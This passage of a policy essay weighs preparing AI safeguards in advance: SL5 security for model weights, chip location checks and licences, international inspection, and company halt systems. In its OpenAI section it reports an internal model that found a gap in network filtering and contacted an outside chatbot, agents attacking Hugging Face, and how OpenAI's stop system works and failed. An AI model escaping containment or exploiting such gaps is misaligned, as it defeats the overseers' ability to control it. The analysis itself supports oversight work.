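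If the chance of needing SL5 is *p*, the expected costs in millions of dollars are 500 for installing everything now, 100 + 600*p* for leaving room, and 3,000*p* for waiting until the need is clear. Leaving room is cheapest when *p* is between about 4 and 67 per cent.

The example leaves out the harm caused by being late, which is unusually high for security. A security programme cannot recover weights that have already been stolen, whereas a late vaccine still protects people who have not been infected. The programme's trigger must therefore come well before a theft. Thiergart and colleagues see SL5 mainly as a way to protect a company close to automating AI research, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks SL5 will probably arrive after that threshold unless companies change course. A company could instead activate SL5 when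 AI systems led an agreed share of its research, provided it set the share low enough to leave the six months.

In July 2026 NIST, the US federal standards agency, published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which compares the threats to AI data centres with existing protection. The draft is voluntary for private companies and lays the groundwork for later guidelines, according to the law firm Wiley's analysis, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. Companies are choosing sites and ordering chips before those guidelines exist.

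### Location checks and usage limits in chips

The protected key that SL5 requires could also help a government find out where a chip is. A trusted server would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with its key and return it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply came from within about 1,000 kilometres. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so the check can confirm that a chip is near a server in a permitted country. A chip that does not answer could be anywhere. An owner who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place.

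A usage limit could let a chip run at full speed only while it held a signed licence file. The licence would expire after, say, 90 days, and the issuer could refuse to renew it. A milder version would limit how many chips can work together, because training a leading model takes thousands of them. A manufacturer could build in either feature but leave it dormant until a law or treaty required it.

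Fitting a chip with a key before sale makes later changes much easier. If the chip has a key and accepts only software signed by its manufacturer, the manufacturer may be able to add a location check with an update. If it has no key, the owner has to replace the chip or attach a separate device, which someone could remove. Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that they prove their identity correctly and reject unsigned code. Dormant features need such tests even more, because nobody uses them in ordinary work.

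The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, directed the Commerce Department to require, within 180 days of enactment, location checks on advanced chips before export. That might be long enough to adapt existing chip features, but it is far too short to design new ones.

### How long a new chip takes to spread

After a new design goes on sale, most of the world's AI computing still consists of older chips. If installed computing grows by a factor of *g* each year, every new chip has the feature and nobody retires old ones, the share of computing with the feature after *t* years is

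1 − 1/*g*^*t*.

If computing doubles every year, the share with the feature is 50 per cent after one year, 75 per cent after two and 87.5 per cent after three. If computing grows by only 30 per cent a year, the share takes about 2.6 years to reach half. These periods begin after the design work is finished. If design took three years, an illustrative figure, half of all computing would have the feature four years after the decision in the faster case.

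Controls on half of the world's AI computing may be far too little. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 2 per cent of that computing. Controls would then have to cover more than 98 per cent of it to rule out such a run on the remaining chips. Even if total computing doubled every year, reaching that level would take about 5.6 years of sales of the new design. After three years, the older chips would make up only an eighth of the total, but they would still provide as much computing as existed when the new design went on sale. Retiring old chips would shorten the wait, while more efficient training methods would lengthen it, because a dangerous run would then need fewer chips.

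A government that needed to act quickly would have to find the older chips and monitor them another way, such as by inspecting the buildings that house them.

### Building the means of a halt first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes that governments build an "off switch". MIRI's *Summary* of its 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* defines this as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to shut down dangerous AI projects and check that nobody is running others. Governments could decide whether to use it after building it.

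An AI disaster might lead governments to order a short pause in one or more countries. The pause would give them time to arrange a longer moratorium, which would have to be global and enforceable. The moratorium would still allow many uses of AI, such as narrow systems for medical research. MIRI warns that a disaster may not come in time, so governments might also act without one.

MIRI believes that a global halt is the only adequate response to the danger, and supports the off switch in case a halt is not yet politically possible. It rejects three alternatives: an American national project to build superintelligence first, light regulation, and a balance in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. But someone who thinks a halt will probably be unnecessary could still support the off switch, just as a government may pay for a vaccine plant it hopes never to use.

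MIRI understates the opposition when it calls it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology. People who expect a halt to do great harm may reasonably fear that having an off switch would make a halt more likely, especially when the switch's main advocates want to use it. The switch would be easier to defend if governments agreed in advance on what evidence would justify a halt and when the halt would end.

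The option may also become more expensive with time. MIRI thinks monitoring chips is promising because the supply chain is "brittle", and would be much less promising if the supply chain expanded before governments acted. A few suppliers are easier to monitor than dozens. MIRI would also restrict the publication of methods that let people build superintelligence with far less computing, and steer leading researchers towards safer work. Both measures restrict people more directly than a chip register does, and neither involves equipment that a government could stockpile.

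### Checking an international agreement

Countries that agreed to a halt would want proof that the others were complying. Their inspectors would need to find the large data centres, count the chips and work out what the chips were being used for, preferably without learning trade or military secrets. MIRI estimates only that building the infrastructure for an off switch "could take years".

Much of this work has to happen in order. Suppose a monitoring device takes 12 months to design, another 12 for both sides to test, and 18 to manufacture and install while inspectors train. Governments that started only when they needed the device would wait 42 months for it. Completing the design and testing beforehand, for a small part of the total cost, would cut the wait to 18 months. Extra money during a crisis would do little to shorten the joint testing, because each side would suspect that the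 other had hidden something in the equipment.

A pilot inspection at one willing company's data centre could show whether this kind of inspection works. Inspectors would compare the chips they found with the manufacturer's sales records, then try to tell permitted work from forbidden training. A second team would secretly run forbidden jobs and move some of the chips. The organisers would record what the inspectors missed, how often they raised false alarms, and whether they saw anything confidential.

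Sampling could make the chip count affordable. If 1 per cent of the chips in a large data centre had been altered, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. Judging what the chips are doing is harder, and a small pilot would leave much uncertainty about how reliably inspectors detect violations. Even if they caught all ten planted violations, their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74 per cent.

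A pilot should also include a highly secure site, because SL5 could obstruct inspection. Chips on an isolated network cannot respond to a location check from outside, and the rules for protected rooms forbid wireless devices and cameras. Inspectors might have to install a trusted server inside the building and visit in person. Architects could plan for this now, but only if security and verification designers work together.

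### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

A company can stop its own work much sooner. In August 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Its new procedures require an alert within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Staff must then pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

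The system failed its next serious test on 20 September, when an internal model trying to answer a research question found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

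OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its changes. The company now trains these models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models search for ways out, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI admits that a more capable model might still get out.

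The company has also built a central system to track and stop the models in its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that a model's output stops at most 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. When a monitor or staff member wants to stop a job, the system marks it as ended. The software that runs the model checks this status when the job next requests output, and refuses the request (凤凰网, *OpenAI部署AI“控制室*, 2026). The delay arises because that software stores recent permissions for a short time. If the central system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working again.

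In standby-capacity terms, the 35 seconds covers only the last step of activation. Under the August procedures, an alert and the decision that follows could take an hour, about a hundred times as long. The September failure also shows why a company needs to test the whole sequence regularly, from the first sign of trouble to the last output.

### Why stopping an industry is much harder

OpenAI's system covers all the research jobs that use its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. Its public services have separate shutdown arrangements. OpenAI owns or rents the computers, knows which jobs are running, and can give orders to the staff. A government trying to stop every company would have none of these advantages.

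Such a government would first need a list of the large computing sites and the jobs running on them, and the legal authority to halt them. It would depend on cloud providers to identify their customers and on companies to stop profitable work, which some would have reason to conceal. Hospitals and power companies might rely on models that run on the same chips, so officials would have to decide in advance which services to keep running. Models that anyone can download would continue to run on private machines, and other countries could refuse to take part.

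The events of August showed that one company's pause does little to slow the others. OpenAI stopped part of its training and put its largest run on hold, while Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September the heads of both companies supported a general slowdown, but their statements helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit, TechSpot reported. Companies that want to pause together may therefore need legal protection as well as a technical system.

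Outsiders would also need evidence that the work had stopped. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement of 23 October that training had restarted. Such a statement may satisfy the public when one company pauses voluntarily, but rivals that had paused their own training for months would want meters on the chips or inspectors on site.

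A halt command at each leading company would still be a useful first stage. If a government could call five companies and have each stop its most dangerous jobs within an hour, it could contain some accidents without a treaty. But if each company independently had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, all five would succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

### Objections to built-in controls

Cost is the simplest objection. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and SL5 would slow research, at a cost that is hard to estimate. A company that accepted these costs when its rivals did not could fall behind them. This is a good argument against activating every control now, but a much weaker one against building prototypes, reserving space or putting a key inside a chip. Governments could also spread the burden by setting the same requirements for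 all large developers.

Misuse is a more serious concern, because whoever issues the licences for chips could threaten to switch off the computing of a company, a political opponent or a whole country. A hacker who stole the signing key might do the same. Designers can reduce the danger by requiring several independent parties to approve each order, just as Thiergart and colleagues want at least two people to authorise sensitive operations on model weights. MIRI considers the risk of entrenched authoritarian power relatively low if countries build the system together. But one government may later gain control of the approving parties, and a treaty can collapse.

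A location check is much safer than a remote off switch because it reveals where a chip is without being able to disable it. Designers must also decide what happens when a control fails. OpenAI's system stops all its frontier research jobs, which is sensible when the loss is an afternoon's work. If the same rule applied to every chip, a faulty server could shut down hospitals. If chips kept running when a control failed, an owner could escape the limit by blocking the connection.

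Buyers may turn to suppliers who offer chips without such controls. The seller would then lose business, and the government would lose track of the chips. This risk depends on whether the rival chips are nearly as good and whether several producing countries adopt the same rule. It is smaller for features that buyers want anyway. A company that fears theft has its own reasons to pay for secret keys and protected memory, which can support a location check later. Few buyers would choose a chip because a foreign government could limit its use, so usage limits probably need an international agreement before they can spread widely.

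### Applying the readiness tests

| Test | SL5 security | Chip controls | Inspection | Company shutdown systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the buyer pay for beforehand? | Suitable sites, chip features and vetting | Secure keys and dormant features in every new chip | Prototypes, a pilot and a core of trained inspectors | Job tracking, monitors and a tested stop command |
| How fast does it decay? | Buildings last for decades, but chips and vetting need renewal | It lasts as long as the chip unless someone breaks the protection | Equipment may need redesign for each new type of chip | Any change to the network can create a gap |
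| Does ordinary work keep it in practice? | Yes for parts in daily use, but not for space left empty | Yes for keys that protect the owner's data, but not for dormant limits | Only if inspectors make regular visits | Partly, if staff stop real jobs and rehearse large halts |
| How long does activation take? | Six months is the target with preparation, and otherwise probably years | Possibly weeks for an update, and years for new chips | Probably more than a year even with a tested prototype | Up to about an hour, including the decision |

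Company shutdown systems are the easiest of these to test, because a company can run an unannounced drill every month and lose only a few minutes of work. Chip features are the most urgent, because if installed computing doubles every year, each month's delay adds about 6 per cent to the stock of computing that lacks them.
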